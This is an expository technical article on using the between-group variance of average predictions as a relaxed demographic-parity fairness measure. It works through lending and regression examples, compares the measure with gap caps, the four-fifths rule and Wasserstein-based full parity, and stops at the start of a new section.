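# Variance of Group Averages as a Fairness Measure: Relaxing Demographic Parity

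## What the criterion says and how it relaxes demographic parity

Algorithmic fairness is the study of how automated predictions differ between groups of people and how to limit those differences. Banks use such predictions to grant loans, employers to screen applicants, and courts to judge the risk that a defendant will reoffend. *Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) lists all three among the settings where fairness is critical. Researchers have defined many fairness criteria, which are mathematical conditions that a predictor either meets or fails. One of them depends only on the average prediction for each group, and counts a predictor as approximately fair when the variance of these averages is small.

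X stands for what the institution knows about a person, such as income or credit history. S stands for the sensitive attribute, which defines the groups, such as sex, race or age. It may be categorical, with a handful of values, or continuous, like age in years. A predictor g(X,S) is a rule that turns X, and S where the law allows its use, into either a decision, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, or a score on a continuous scale. Credit models often produce both. Charpentier (2022), in *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models*, describes how such a model first computes a score and then compares it with a threshold to reach a decision.

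### Demographic parity and mean parity

Demographic parity requires g(X,S) to be statistically independent of S. This means that the outputs have the same distribution in every group, so P(g ≤ t | S = s) equals P(g ≤ t) for every group s and every cut-off t. Some authors call it statistical parity or independence. Baer, Gilbert and Wells (2019), in *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models*, describe it as a strong criterion because no aspect of the distribution may depend on the group. They also mention a weaker form, in which only the expected value, and possibly the variance, must not depend on the group.

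Papers use the term "demographic parity" differently. In *Wasserstein Fair Classification*, Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues (2019) use it only for equal rates of yes decisions across groups. They use "strong demographic parity" when the underlying scores are independent of the group, which is the definition above applied to scores.

Mean parity relaxes demographic parity by requiring only that the average prediction, E[g(X,S) | S = s], be the same for every s. *Mean Parity Fair Regression in RKHS* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes this as the average being constant with respect to the sensitive attributes. The groups' prediction distributions can still differ in spread, tails and shape.

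Petrulionyte, Mairal and Arbel (2026), in *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression*, justify the weaker condition with cases where the concern is a systematic shift in the average. In job advertising, for example, one may want no demographic profile to see lower-salary offers on average. But groups can also differ in how much they value remote work, flexible hours or a short commute, and forcing recommendations to be fully independent of the profile risks erasing those differences and serving everybody worse. Requiring only equal average salaries leaves room for these differences in preference. The argument depends on the harm being a matter of averages, which someone has to establish case by case.

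### A variance of averages

Group averages in real data are almost never exactly equal, so a usable criterion needs a measure of how unequal they are. Let m(s) = E[g(X,S) | S = s] be the average prediction in group s, and let μ = E[g(X,S)] be the average over everyone. Now pick a person at random and look up the average of that person's group. The result, m(S), is a random quantity, and its variance is the between-group variance of predictions:

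V(g) = Var(E[g(X,S) | S]) = Σ p(s) · (m(s) − μ)²

where p(s) is the share of group s in the population and the sum runs over all groups. For a continuous attribute an integral replaces the sum. The criterion is then

V(g) ≤ ε

where ε, the tolerance, is the largest between-group variance that the institution or its regulator will accept. V is in squared units, so its square root, the standard deviation of the group averages, is easier to read: for approval rates it comes out in percentage points.

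Bénesse, Gamboa and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis*, take this measure from engineering statistics, where analysts study how much each input affects the output of a black-box model. They use Var(E[f(X)|S]) as the measure for statistical parity and call a model approximately fair if this variance is at most a small ε, rather than exactly zero. Petrulionyte and colleagues call the same quantity DPVar and add it to the prediction error as a penalty during training instead of setting a hard limit.

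The criterion bounds V, the variance of the group averages E[g|S], but does not limit Var(g|S), the variance within each group. Predictions can therefore vary widely and still satisfy it. A lender that decides each application by tossing a fair coin has V = 0, even though its decisions have the largest variance possible for yes/no decisions. If a lender instead gives every member of one group a score of 0.4 and every member of another a score of 0.6, the scores do not vary within either group, so all of their variance is between groups.

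The law of total variance makes this division exact. Split each prediction's distance from the overall mean into two parts:

g − μ = (g − m(S)) + (m(S) − μ)

Square both sides and take the expectation. The cross term is 2·E[(g − m(S))·(m(S) − μ)]. Inside any one group, m(S) − μ is a constant, while g − m(S) averages to zero by the definition of m, so the cross term vanishes. What remains is

Var(g) = E[Var(g|S)] + Var(E[g|S])

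Total variance is within-group variance plus between-group variance. The criterion caps only the between-group term.

The link to demographic parity takes a few short steps. If g(X,S) is independent of S, knowledge of the group does not change the distribution of the output, and therefore does not change its mean, so independence implies mean parity. A variance is zero exactly when the quantity in question is constant (up to events of probability zero), so V(g) = 0 and mean parity are the same condition. And V(g) = 0 of course implies V(g) ≤ ε. In symbols:

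g independent of S ⇒ m(s) = μ for every s ⇔ V(g) = 0 ⇒ V(g) ≤ ε

The criterion relaxes demographic parity in two ways. It compares only the means of the groups' distributions, and it allows some difference between those means.

For yes/no decisions, comparing group averages is equivalent to comparing full distributions. The average of a variable that takes only the values 0 and 1 is the probability of a 1, so m(s) is the approval rate of group s. This rate determines the whole distribution, so equal averages imply equal distributions, and mean parity coincides with demographic parity. The equivalence does not hold for scores. If everyone in one group scores 0.5, while half of another group scores 0.2 and half 0.8, then V is zero, but a threshold of 0.6 approves nobody in the first group and half of the second. Bénesse and colleagues define statistical parity as full independence and then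 measure it with V, which is exact for decisions but not for scores.

A lender that uses both scores and decisions derived from them therefore has two between-group variances, and an audit has to specify which one it measures. Jiang and colleagues add that parity of decisions at one threshold does not guarantee parity at another. A bank that tightens its approval threshold may lose parity even if its scoring model hasn't changed.

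Some other relaxations of demographic parity constrain the whole distribution. *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) describes one for scores, in which each group's cumulative distribution may differ from the overall one by at most that group's slack at every cut-off. *Information-Theoretic Fairness with A Bounded Statistical Parity Constraint* (2025) caps the mutual information between output and attribute, which measures how much the output reveals about the group. Setting the slack or the cap to zero gives full demographic parity, whereas setting ε to zero gives only mean parity. *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* (2026) requires equality only at a chosen set of quantiles or thresholds, so the constraint approaches full parity as the set grows.

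Like demographic parity, V ignores the true outcome, such as whether a borrower repays. Baer and colleagues quote an objection by the computer scientist Moritz Hardt and his co-authors that a decision-maker can accept qualified people in one group and random people in another, as long as the percentages match. A bank that did this would have V = 0. Replacing the prediction with its error partly answers this objection, and *A Survey of Learning Criteria Going Beyond the Usual Risk* (2021) states the same "variance at most ε" condition for each group's average loss.

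### A lending example

Suppose three groups make up 60, 30 and 10 percent of a lender's applicants and have approval rates of 50, 45 and 30 percent, respectively. The overall approval rate is 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.465.

| Share of applicants | Approval rate | Distance from 0.465 | Share × squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.50 | +0.035 | 0.00074 |
| 30% | 0.45 | −0.015 | 0.00007 |
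| 10% | 0.30 | −0.165 | 0.00272 |

The last column adds up to V ≈ 0.0035, so the standard deviation of the group averages is about 0.059, or 6 percentage points. More than three quarters of V comes from the smallest group. Weighting by size reduces that group's contribution, but its average is so far from the overall average that the squared distance more than offsets its small weight.

V = 0.0035 is small relative to the total variance of the decisions, even though the largest gap between two groups is 20 points (50 versus 30 percent), which few people would call negligible. The total variance of a yes/no variable with mean 0.465 is 0.465 × 0.535 ≈ 0.249, so V is only 1.4 percent of it.

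Both figures are correct. Individual yes/no decisions vary widely because each one is either 0 or 1, far from the average, so the variance within groups is much larger than the variance between them. Suppose the lender instead issued scores with the same three group averages but a standard deviation of only 0.1 inside each group. V would still be 0.0035, but its share of the total variance would rise to about 26 percent. Bénesse and colleagues use this share, which is called the first-order Sobol' index in sensitivity analysis. It conveniently runs from 0 to 1 whatever the units of the prediction, but a reader who sees "1.4 percent" without the approval rates will probably underestimate the disparity.

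With only two groups the formula becomes very simple. Let their shares be p and 1 − p, and let d be the gap between their averages. The overall mean lies between the two averages, closer to that of the larger group: the group with share p is (1 − p)·d away from it, and the other group is p·d away. Hence

V = p·(1 − p)²·d² + (1 − p)·p²·d² = p(1 − p)·d²

If two groups are the same size and their averages differ by d, the variance is d²/4 and the standard deviation is d/2. If one of the two groups makes up 1 percent of the population, the standard deviation is only about d/10.

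V also depends heavily on how the auditor defines the groups. Suppose the lender reports its 30 percent and 10 percent groups as a single minority category. Their joint approval rate is 0.4125, the gap to the majority is 8.75 points, and V = 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.0875² ≈ 0.0018, roughly half its previous value, although no lending decision has changed. Merging groups can never raise V because, by the law of total variance, any difference between the merged groups' averages moves into the within-group term, which V excludes.

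### What a tolerance guarantees

V is a single number for the whole population, but members of a particular group will want to know how far their group can fall behind, which depends on the group's size.

Take a group with share p whose average lies a distance δ from the overall mean. It contributes p·δ² to V. The rest of the population has to balance it, so the average over everyone else must lie p·δ/(1 − p) on the other side of the mean. The others contribute least to V when all their groups sit exactly at that point, in which case they add p²·δ²/(1 − p). Together:

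V ≥ p·δ² + p²·δ²/(1 − p) = p·δ²/(1 − p)

If V is at most ε, it follows that

δ ≤ √(ε(1 − p)/p)

A similar argument bounds the gap between the averages of two groups with shares p and q. For a given gap, V is smallest when the two groups' share-weighted deviations from the overall mean cancel and every other group's average equals that mean, which gives V = gap² · pq/(p + q). If V is at most ε, the gap is therefore at most √(ε(1/p + 1/q)). Both limits are attainable, so V and the group shares alone cannot give a tighter guarantee.

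The lending example comes close to both limits. With ε equal to the example's actual V of 0.0035, a group with a 10 percent share of the population could lie at most 17.8 points from the overall rate, and it lies 16.5 points away. The groups with 10 and 60 percent shares could be at most 20.3 points apart, and they are 20 points apart.

Now suppose a regulator sets what looks like a strict standard, a standard deviation of 0.01, or one percentage point (ε = 0.0001). The guarantee for a single group weakens quickly as the group gets smaller:

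| Group's share of the population | Largest possible distance from the overall mean |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 points |
| 30% | 1.5 points |
| 10% | 3.0 points |
| 1% | 9.9 points |
| 0.1% | 31.6 points |

A group that makes up 1 percent of applicants can still have an approval rate about 10 points from the average. Among 100,000 applicants, such a group has 1,000 people, and if its rate is 10 points below average, about 100 fewer of them get loans than would at the average rate. To keep the group within 2 points of the average, the regulator would have to lower the allowed standard deviation to 0.002, a fifth of the original limit.

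### Caps on the largest gap, and the four-fifths rule

A cap on the largest gap protects every group equally, whatever its size. *FairSplit* (2026), which presents a method for training fair classifiers, measures the parity gap as the largest distance between any two groups' mean outputs. *Private Rate-Constrained Optimization with Applications to Fair Learning* (2025) uses a similar constraint, under which the rate of each possible prediction in any group may exceed the rate among everyone else by at most a constant γ. In the lending example, the smallest group's approval rate is 18.3 points below that of all other applicants. The gap would be the same if the group made up 0.1 percent of the pool and the others kept their relative sizes.

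A cap on the largest gap between group averages also caps V, whatever the group shares. If no two averages are more than G apart, they all lie in an interval of length G, so their variance is at most G²/4. A cap on V also limits the gap, but that limit depends on the shares of the two smallest groups. For the lender, these are 10 and 30 percent, so guaranteeing through V alone that no two groups are more than 5 points apart requires a tolerance of ε = 0.05²/(1/0.1 + 1/0.3) ≈ 0.00019, a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If a new group making up 1 percent of applicants appeared, that tolerance would no longer guarantee the 5-point limit.

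American employment law has long used a ratio instead of a difference. The four-fifths rule is part of the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which are among the regulations of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024). Under this rule, federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80 percent of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant.

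The rule covers hiring and promotion, not loans, but the same calculation works for any set of rates. In the lending example, the middle group passes with a ratio of 0.45/0.50 = 0.90, and the smallest group fails with 0.30/0.50 = 0.60.

In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which issues legal opinions for the US Justice Department, concluded that the guidelines "embrace an unconstitutional reading of Title VII", the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The EEOC has moved to withdraw them. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the proposal went to the White House for review. The National Law Review reported that the federal agenda projected a final action in November 2026, with effect from January 2027.

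As a piece of mathematics the ratio is still a useful contrast, because it reacts to different things than V does.

| Case | Standard deviation of group averages | Largest gap | Lowest ratio to the highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lending example | 5.9 points | 20 points | 0.60 |
| Same approval rates, but group shares of 69, 30 and 1 percent | 2.9 points | 20 points | 0.60 |
| Two equal groups, rates of 5 and 3 percent | 1.0 point | 2 points | 0.60 |
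| Two equal groups, rates of 95 and 77 percent | 9.0 points | 18 points | 0.81 |

When the smallest group shrinks from 10 percent of applicants to 1 percent, the standard deviation halves, while the gap and the ratio stay the same. The ratio is strictest where approvals are rare. The lender that approves 5 percent of one group and 3 percent of the other fails, though its groups are only 2 points apart, while the lender that approves 95 and 77 percent passes. That may be reasonable for a scarce good, where 5 against 3 percent means that one group's chances are two thirds better. But the ratio also depends on which outcome one counts. The lender that approves 95 and 77 percent refuses 5 and 23 percent, so one group is refused more than four times as often as the other. V and the largest gap are the same whether one counts approvals or refusals.

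The variance weights groups by size because it is an average over people. Each person contributes the squared distance between their own group's average and the overall average, so a group of 60,000 people contributes 60,000 times. In *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables*, Shilova, Malherbe and colleagues (2025) search for the division of a population that reveals the most discrimination. They defend the weights because they account for a group's impact on the population. Weights also make the measure workable for continuous attributes. Hardly any two people share an exact age in days, and a cap on the largest gap between the averages for exact ages would depend on whichever age happened to have the most extreme average.

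But small minorities are often the groups that anti-discrimination rules exist to protect, and V protects them least. When groups are few and distinct, the algebra does not require weighting them by population. Equal weights for the lender's three groups would raise the variance from 0.0035 to 0.0072 and make the guarantee the same for each group. However, the averages of very small groups have the most sampling error, and equal weights would count those averages as much as any others.

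## What mean parity costs and what full parity adds

The most accurate predictor usually has different averages in different groups, so a cap on V costs accuracy. The cost has an exact formula if error means the squared difference between prediction and outcome, the number of groups is finite, the predictor may use S, and the best unconstrained predictor is available. That predictor is f*(x,s) = E[Y | X = x, S = s], the average outcome Y among people in group s with features x. For any other predictor g,

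E[(Y − g)²] = E[(Y − f*)²] + E[(g − f*)²]

No predictor can remove E[(Y − f*)²], the noise in the outcomes. A fairness constraint therefore increases the mean squared error by E[(g − f*)²], the average squared difference between g and f*.

### The cheapest way to meet a tolerance

Let m*(s) be the average of f* in group s and m(s) the average of g. Within one group, the average squared change is at least the square of the average change:

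E[(g − f*)² | S = s] ≥ (m(s) − m*(s))²

The two sides are equal only if every prediction in the group changes by the same amount. V(g) depends only on the group averages, so unequal changes within a group would add error without reducing V. The best predictor therefore adds the same constant to every prediction in a group, and only the constant for each group remains to be chosen.

A change in the overall average μ would also add error without reducing V, so μ stays where it is. The rest is geometry. Treat the groups' deviations from μ as the coordinates of a point, with squared distances weighted by group share. The point for f* lies at distance √V(f*) from the origin, and the criterion requires a point within √ε of it. The nearest such point is on the straight line to the origin, so every group's deviation shrinks by the same factor:

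m(s) − μ = √(ε/V(f*)) · (m*(s) − μ)

The distance travelled is √V(f*) − √ε, which gives

added error = (√V(f*) − √ε)²

If V(f*), the between-group variance of the best predictor, is already at most ε, the constraint changes nothing. Mean parity is the case ε = 0, and it raises squared error by V(f*).

Suppose a regulator limits the standard deviation between groups to one percentage point. The lender's three groups have average scores of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.30, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points. Each group's distance from the overall average therefore shrinks to 17 percent of its size, and the group averages become 0.471, 0.462 and 0.437. Members of the largest group lose 2.9 points each, while members of the smallest gain 13.7. The added error is about 0.0024.

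Early reductions in the standard deviation of the group averages add less squared error than later ones. Cutting it by a tenth adds 1 percent of the total increase in error needed to reach mean parity, while removing the final tenth adds 19 percent. A penalty leads to the same family of predictors as a hard limit. Minimizing the squared error plus λ·V(g) shrinks the deviations by the factor 1/(1 + λ), so each penalty weight corresponds to some tolerance.

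The formula assumes that predictions can take any value. If scores must stay between 0 and 1, an applicant's score of 0.01 cannot fall by 2.9 points, so the true cost is somewhat higher.

### Full parity and the Wasserstein barycenter

Full demographic parity requires the groups to share one distribution of predictions, so its cost depends on how far apart the distributions are. The usual measure for squared error is the 2-Wasserstein distance. Pair the values of one distribution with those of another and take the average squared difference within pairs. The squared distance W₂² is the smallest average that any pairing can achieve. For numbers on a line the best pairing goes by rank, lowest with lowest and median with median. If Q(u) is the prediction at rank u, with u running from 0 to 1, then

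W₂²(ν₁, ν₂) = ∫ (Q₁(u) − Q₂(u))² du

The Wasserstein barycenter of several distributions is the distribution with the smallest weighted average squared Wasserstein distance to them. For distributions on a line, its value at each rank is the weighted average of their values at that rank.

*Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (Chzhen, Denis and colleagues, 2020) proved that the best predictor under full parity gives every group this barycenter as its distribution of predictions, if the predictions of f* have a density in each group. The predictor's added error is the weighted average squared distance from the groups' distributions to the barycenter. It takes a person's rank within their own group and returns the average, weighted by group share, of all the groups' predictions at that rank.

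They illustrate the rule with salaries. Suppose a minority makes up 20 percent of candidates, and the market salary at the 70th percentile is 40,000 in the minority and 50,000 in the majority. Everyone at that percentile then gets 0.2 × 40,000 + 0.8 × 50,000 = 48,000. An employer who hires one person from each group pays 6,000 more than at market salaries. Total pay across the whole population does not change, because for every minority candidate paid 8,000 more, four majority candidates are each paid 2,000 less.

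Whether the averaging rule holds depends on the error measure. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity* that it also holds for cross-entropy, a common loss for predicted probabilities. For absolute error, the best common distribution generally has no closed-form expression.

### The price of shape

The Wasserstein distance splits into a part for means and a part for everything else. Write each group's curve as Q(u) = m + C(u), where m is the mean and C is the centred curve, which averages to zero over all ranks. Then

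∫ (Q₁ − Q₂)² du = (m₁ − m₂)² + ∫ (C₁ − C₂)² du

because the cross term, 2(m₁ − m₂)·∫ (C₁ − C₂) du, is zero. The same split applies to each group's distance from the barycenter. Averaged over groups, the mean parts add up to V(f*), so

cost of full parity = V(f*) + shape term

where the shape term is the weighted average squared distance between the groups' centred distributions and their own barycenter. Mean parity costs V(f*), and the shape term is what full parity adds. It is zero only if the groups' distributions are shifted copies of one another.

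For normal distributions the shape is just the standard deviation, and the shape term is the variance of the groups' standard deviations. Tierny, Charpentier and Hu (2025), in *Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models under Demographic Parity Constraint*, derived this formula for linear models with normally distributed features:

unfairness = Var(E[f|S]) + Var(sd(f|S))

They then trace the unfairness to four sources. Three make up the variance of the means. In a salary model, these would be a coefficient on sex itself, a difference between men and women in average experience, and the interaction of the two. The fourth is structural. Experience may vary more among men than among women, which spreads out men's predictions even if the averages are equal.

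Their tests on real data measure unfairness by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest difference in pass rates between two groups at any cut-off. The distance started at 0.61 for predictions of crime in US communities, 0.43 for law students' grades and 0.15 for a blood-pressure reading in intensive care. Leaving S out of the regression lowered these to 0.55, 0.13 and 0.14, so only the law-school figure fell much. An earlier correction that allows for differences in means but not in spread gave 0.20, 0.15 and 0.13, and their own correction gave 0.12, 0.07 and 0.03. The typical prediction error rose from 0.15 to 0.19 on the crime data and hardly rose on the other two datasets.

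### An example with two groups

Suppose groups A and B are the same size and the predictions in each are normally distributed. Group A has mean 0.45 and standard deviation 0.10, and group B has mean 0.55 and standard deviation 0.20. The means differ by 0.1, so V(f*) = 0.1²/4 = 0.0025. The standard deviations also differ by 0.1, so the shape term is also 0.0025.

| Requirement | Group A: mean, SD | Group B: mean, SD | Added error |
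|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45, 0.10 | 0.55, 0.20 | 0 |
| Half the gap in means | 0.475, 0.10 | 0.525, 0.20 | 0.000625 |
| Mean parity | 0.50, 0.10 | 0.50, 0.20 | 0.0025 |
| Half the gap in means and in SDs | 0.475, 0.125 | 0.525, 0.175 | 0.00125 |
| Full parity | 0.50, 0.15 | 0.50, 0.15 | 0.0050 |

Mean parity moves every prediction by 0.05. Full parity moves predictions by different amounts, depending on rank within the group. A person one standard deviation above their group's average has a prediction of 0.55 in group A and 0.75 in group B. Mean parity changes these to 0.60 and 0.70, and full parity changes both to 0.65.

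The table's half-way row for means and standard deviations comes from a formula in Chzhen and Schreuder (2020), in *A minimax framework for quantifying risk-fairness trade-off in regression*. They define the unfairness U(f) as the weighted average squared Wasserstein distance to the barycenter, and require U(f) to be at most a fraction α of U(f*). The best predictor is then a blend, √α times f* plus (1 − √α) times the full-parity predictor, and

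added error = (1 − √α)² · U(f*)

Substituting ε = α·V(f*) into the cost of a capped V gives (1 − √α)²·V(f*), the same expression with V in place of U. The expressions match because their proof rests on a lemma that applies in any space where weighted averages of points exist: the lowest-cost way to bring the points closer together is to move each one the same fraction of the way to the average. The lemma gives the rule for V when the points are group means, and their rule when the points are whole distributions.

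Halving the unfairness U (α = 1/2) costs only about 8.5 percent as much as full parity. But U is a squared measure, so this narrows the actual gaps by only 29 percent. Halving the gaps requires α = 1/4 and costs 25 percent as much as full parity, which is 0.00125 in the example.

The framework also lets the user choose the group weights in the measures of both error and unfairness. Weights equal to population shares move a minority most of the way to the majority. With equal weights, the two groups meet in the middle, and with weights inversely proportional to group size, the majority moves most of the way to the minority.

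### Limits on the gap at each rank

Chzhen and Schreuder limit unfairness relative to that of f*. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (Wang, Zhang and Wong, 2026) sets an absolute limit instead, requiring the Wasserstein distance between any two groups' prediction distributions to be at most ε. Like a cap on the largest gap between averages, this limit protects a small group as much as a large one.

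For two groups and squared error they obtained exact solutions. Let D(u) = Q_B(u) − Q_A(u) be the gap between the groups at rank u. The added error separates into a cost for changing the groups' weighted average at each rank and a cost for changing D. Only D affects fairness, so the best solution leaves the weighted average alone. The treatment of D depends on the version of the distance:

- W₂, based on the average squared gap, shrinks D by the same factor at every rank.
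- W₁, based on the average absolute gap, reduces every gap by a fixed amount and closes those that are smaller than that amount.
- W∞, the largest gap at any rank, cuts larger gaps down to ε and leaves the others as they are.

A cap on V fits into the same picture. For two groups it limits only the average of D, and the cheapest way to meet it is to subtract a constant from D at every rank. Applied to groups A and B, the rules give these predictions (A / B):

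| Rule | 16th percentile | Median | 98th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.35 / 0.35 | 0.45 / 0.55 | 0.65 / 0.95 |
| Mean parity | 0.40 / 0.30 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.70 / 0.90 |
| W₁, each gap reduced by 0.10 | 0.35 / 0.35 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.70 / 0.90 |
| W₂, each gap halved | 0.35 / 0.35 | 0.475 / 0.525 | 0.725 / 0.875 |
| W∞, no gap above 0.10 | 0.35 / 0.35 | 0.45 / 0.55 | 0.75 / 0.85 |
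| Full parity | 0.35 / 0.35 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.80 / 0.80 |

The column for the 16th percentile shows a drawback of mean parity. The groups started out equal at that rank, and the uniform shift opened a gap of 0.10 in favour of group A. Equal averages require only that gaps cancel out overall, and this one helps to offset group B's remaining advantage at the top. The Wasserstein rules never widen or reverse a gap.

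With three or more groups, W∞ still has a fairly simple solution. At each rank, one chooses an interval of width ε and moves every group's prediction into it. W₁ and W₂ generally require numerical optimization.

### Cut-offs

Suppose a lender adjusts its normally distributed scores so that groups A and B both have a mean of 0.5, but leaves their standard deviations at 0.10 and 0.20. If it approves everyone who scores above 0.7, the cut-off is two standard deviations above the mean for group A and one for group B, so 2.3 percent of group A and 15.9 percent of group B pass. V is zero for the scores but about 0.0046 for the decisions, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points. The pass rates are equal only at a cut-off of 0.5. Below that, group A passes more often. At a cut-off of 0.3, for example, 97.7 percent of group A and 84.1 percent of group B pass.

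Mean parity helped at 0.7, where the pass rates would otherwise have been 0.6 and 22.7 percent. But someone who saw only V = 0 would have no reason to suspect that a member of group B is still seven times as likely to be approved.

This matters because several methods for training classifiers constrain average scores to equalize decisions. A classifier's rate of yes decisions jumps as scores cross its threshold, usually zero, which makes the rate hard to optimize. Some methods therefore replace the decision with the score in the constraint. With two groups, this caps the gap between average scores, which is equivalent to capping V for the scores.

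Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, showed that a classifier can satisfy such a constraint perfectly and still treat the groups very differently. One reason is that raising the intercept, the constant term in the score, raises everybody's score by the same amount. This leaves the gap in averages unchanged but changes who is above the cut-off. In the lending example, adding 0.2 to every score has the same effect as lowering the cut-off from 0.7 to 0.5. The difference in approval rates falls from 13.6 points to zero, while V stays the same.

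The other reason is that a flexible model can meet the constraint by making large changes to a few scores. In a group of 1,000 people, raising ten scores by 10 each lifts the average by 0.1 and changes at most ten decisions. Lohaus and colleagues trained flexible classifiers on 1,000 records from Adult, a standard dataset for testing fairness methods. Tightening the fairness tolerance reduced the gap in decisions for simpler models, but had no effect when they regularized the model only weakly, so that it could fit complex patterns.

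They keep the relaxed constraint but do not assume that satisfying it closes the gap in actual decisions. They add it to the training objective with an adjustable weight, measure the gap for each weight, and search for the weight at which the gap is zero. They also prove that, under mild conditions, the gap changes continuously with the weight, so a search between a weight that favours one group and a weight that favours the other will find one where the gap is zero.

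In *Fair Regression via Plug-In Estimator and Recalibration*, Chzhen, Denis and colleagues compared random forests trained under a constraint on average predictions with forests recalibrated to approximate full parity. On the crime data, the largest difference in pass rates between groups at any cut-off was 21 points under the constraint on averages and 9 points after recalibration. On three of the other four datasets, it was 6 to 9 points under the constraint and 3 to 5 after recalibration, and on the last it was 2 points for both. The two methods had similar errors. In theory, the best mean-parity predictor is at least as accurate as the best full-parity predictor, but neither algorithm necessarily produced the best predictor of its kind.

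The objection about cut-offs is weaker when the prediction is the outcome. An insurer that charges each customer the predicted premium applies no threshold, and a group's total bill is its average premium times its size. If the stated aim is that men and women pay the same on average, V directly measures how far the premiums depart from that aim. The job-advertising argument for mean parity is of this kind.

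Rules about money often cover more than the mean. According to *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints*, the European Union's Pay Transparency Directive and Britain's gender pay gap regulations require reports on medians and quartiles, which can differ between groups even when average pay is equal.

### Parity only where it matters

If a known cut-off decides the outcome, a constraint can target it directly. The localized approach fixes the share of each group that may fall below chosen thresholds. Its optimal predictor leaves most people's predictions unchanged and moves those near a threshold across it.

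In the example, equalizing approval rates at a threshold of 0.7 changes the predictions least when 9.1 percent of each group is approved. Predictions between 0.583 and 0.7 in group A rise to 0.7, and predictions between 0.7 and 0.817 in group B fall to just below 0.7. All other predictions stay the same.

Le Nhat, Denis and Hebiri (2026), in *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression*, go further and require the groups' distributions to agree everywhere above the threshold. Their examples are a hospital that monitors its highest-risk patients and an agency that ranks applicants for subsidized housing. Their optimal predictor applies the averaged-rank rule to the top share of each group and keeps everyone else's original prediction, capped at the threshold.

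| Requirement | Added error | Group A above 0.7 | Group B above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.6% | 22.7% |
| Mean parity | 0.0025 | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| Equal pass rates at 0.7 | 0.0006 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Equal distributions above 0.7 | 0.0021 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Full parity | 0.0050 | 9.1% | 9.1% |

Here both localized constraints equalize approvals with less sacrifice than mean parity, which does not equalize them at all. So mean parity of scores is a poor choice for a lender with a fixed cut-off.

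The localized constraints also have drawbacks. Equalizing pass rates at 0.7 only narrows the gap between the groups' average scores from 10 points to 8.6. If the lender later moves the cut-off to 0.6, the pass rates are no longer equal. The adjustment also creates an abrupt jump between similar applicants. An applicant in group A with a prediction of 0.59 rises to 0.70 and gets the loan, while another with 0.58 stays at 0.58.

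### When the predictor may not use S

All of these corrections treat people differently according to their group, so they require S for each new person. The law may forbid using S this way, or the institution may not have it. The institution could instead guess each person's group from X and apply that group's shift, but wrong guesses undo part of the correction.

Suppose two equal groups have averages 0.10 apart and group membership is guessed correctly for 80 percent of each group. The correction is meant to move everyone in the lower group up by 0.05, but one fifth of them move down by 0.05, so the group's average rises by only 0.03. The other group's average falls by 0.03, leaving a gap of 0.04. Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, report a similar failure for full parity on simulated data, where corrections based on a guessed group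 left the groups with different distributions.

Mean parity is still attainable with a larger shift. The relevant quantity for groups 1 and 2, with shares p₁ and p₂, is

Δ(x) = P(S = 1 | X = x)/p₁ − P(S = 2 | X = x)/p₂

Δ(x) is positive for people whose features are more typical of group 1 and negative for those whose features are more typical of group 2. The gap between the groups' averages is E[g(X)·Δ(X)], and subtracting a multiple of Δ(x) from each prediction closes it with the least added error. If every guess in the example is equally reliable, predictions shift by 0.083 instead of 0.05. The added error is 0.0069, nearly three times the 0.0025 that the same correction would add if S were available. One fifth of the disadvantaged group see their predictions fall by 0.083.

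Full parity is harder still. When S is available, the problem reduces to choosing distributions, because a person's group and rank determine the new prediction. Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan (2024) point out in *Regression under demographic parity constraints via unlabeled post-processing* that this reduction requires knowing S for each new person. They instead restrict predictions to a grid of values and use estimates of each person's group probabilities to solve numerically for the best (slightly randomized) rule.

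Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, characterized the best fair predictor for two groups. It depends on the expected outcome and on Δ(x), and it has no explicit formula. It also may not preserve the order of people within a group. Two women with the same expected salary can receive different predictions because one of them has a hobby more common among men, even if the hobby has no bearing on pay. The best fair predictor can therefore still depend on people's probable group even when a rule forbids using S. Divol and Gaucher describe this as indirect disparate treatment.

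## Linear and kernel regression with a cap on the variance explained by group

The corrections above adjust the output of a good predictor. An older approach builds the fairness requirement into the fitting of a regression model. Calders, Karim and colleagues did this in *Controlling Attribute Effect in Linear Regression* (2013), requiring a linear model to have the same average prediction in every group. Wei and Li credit them with a closed-form solution based on Lagrange multipliers, the standard tool for minimizing a function subject to equality constraints.

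With two groups the algebra is short. A linear model predicts x·b, where x lists a person's features and b the coefficients. Let d be the difference between the groups' average features. The gap between their average predictions is d·b, so mean parity is a single linear equation, d·b = 0. If b₀ is the ordinary least-squares solution and M is the matrix of average products of the features, the best coefficients that satisfy the equation are

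b = b₀ − M⁻¹d · (d·b₀)/(d·M⁻¹d)

If the features include an intercept and an indicator for the group, only those two coefficients change, which shifts every prediction in a group by the same amount. If the model leaves out the group indicator, the coefficients on the other features have to change instead.

### Separating the features from the sensitive attributes

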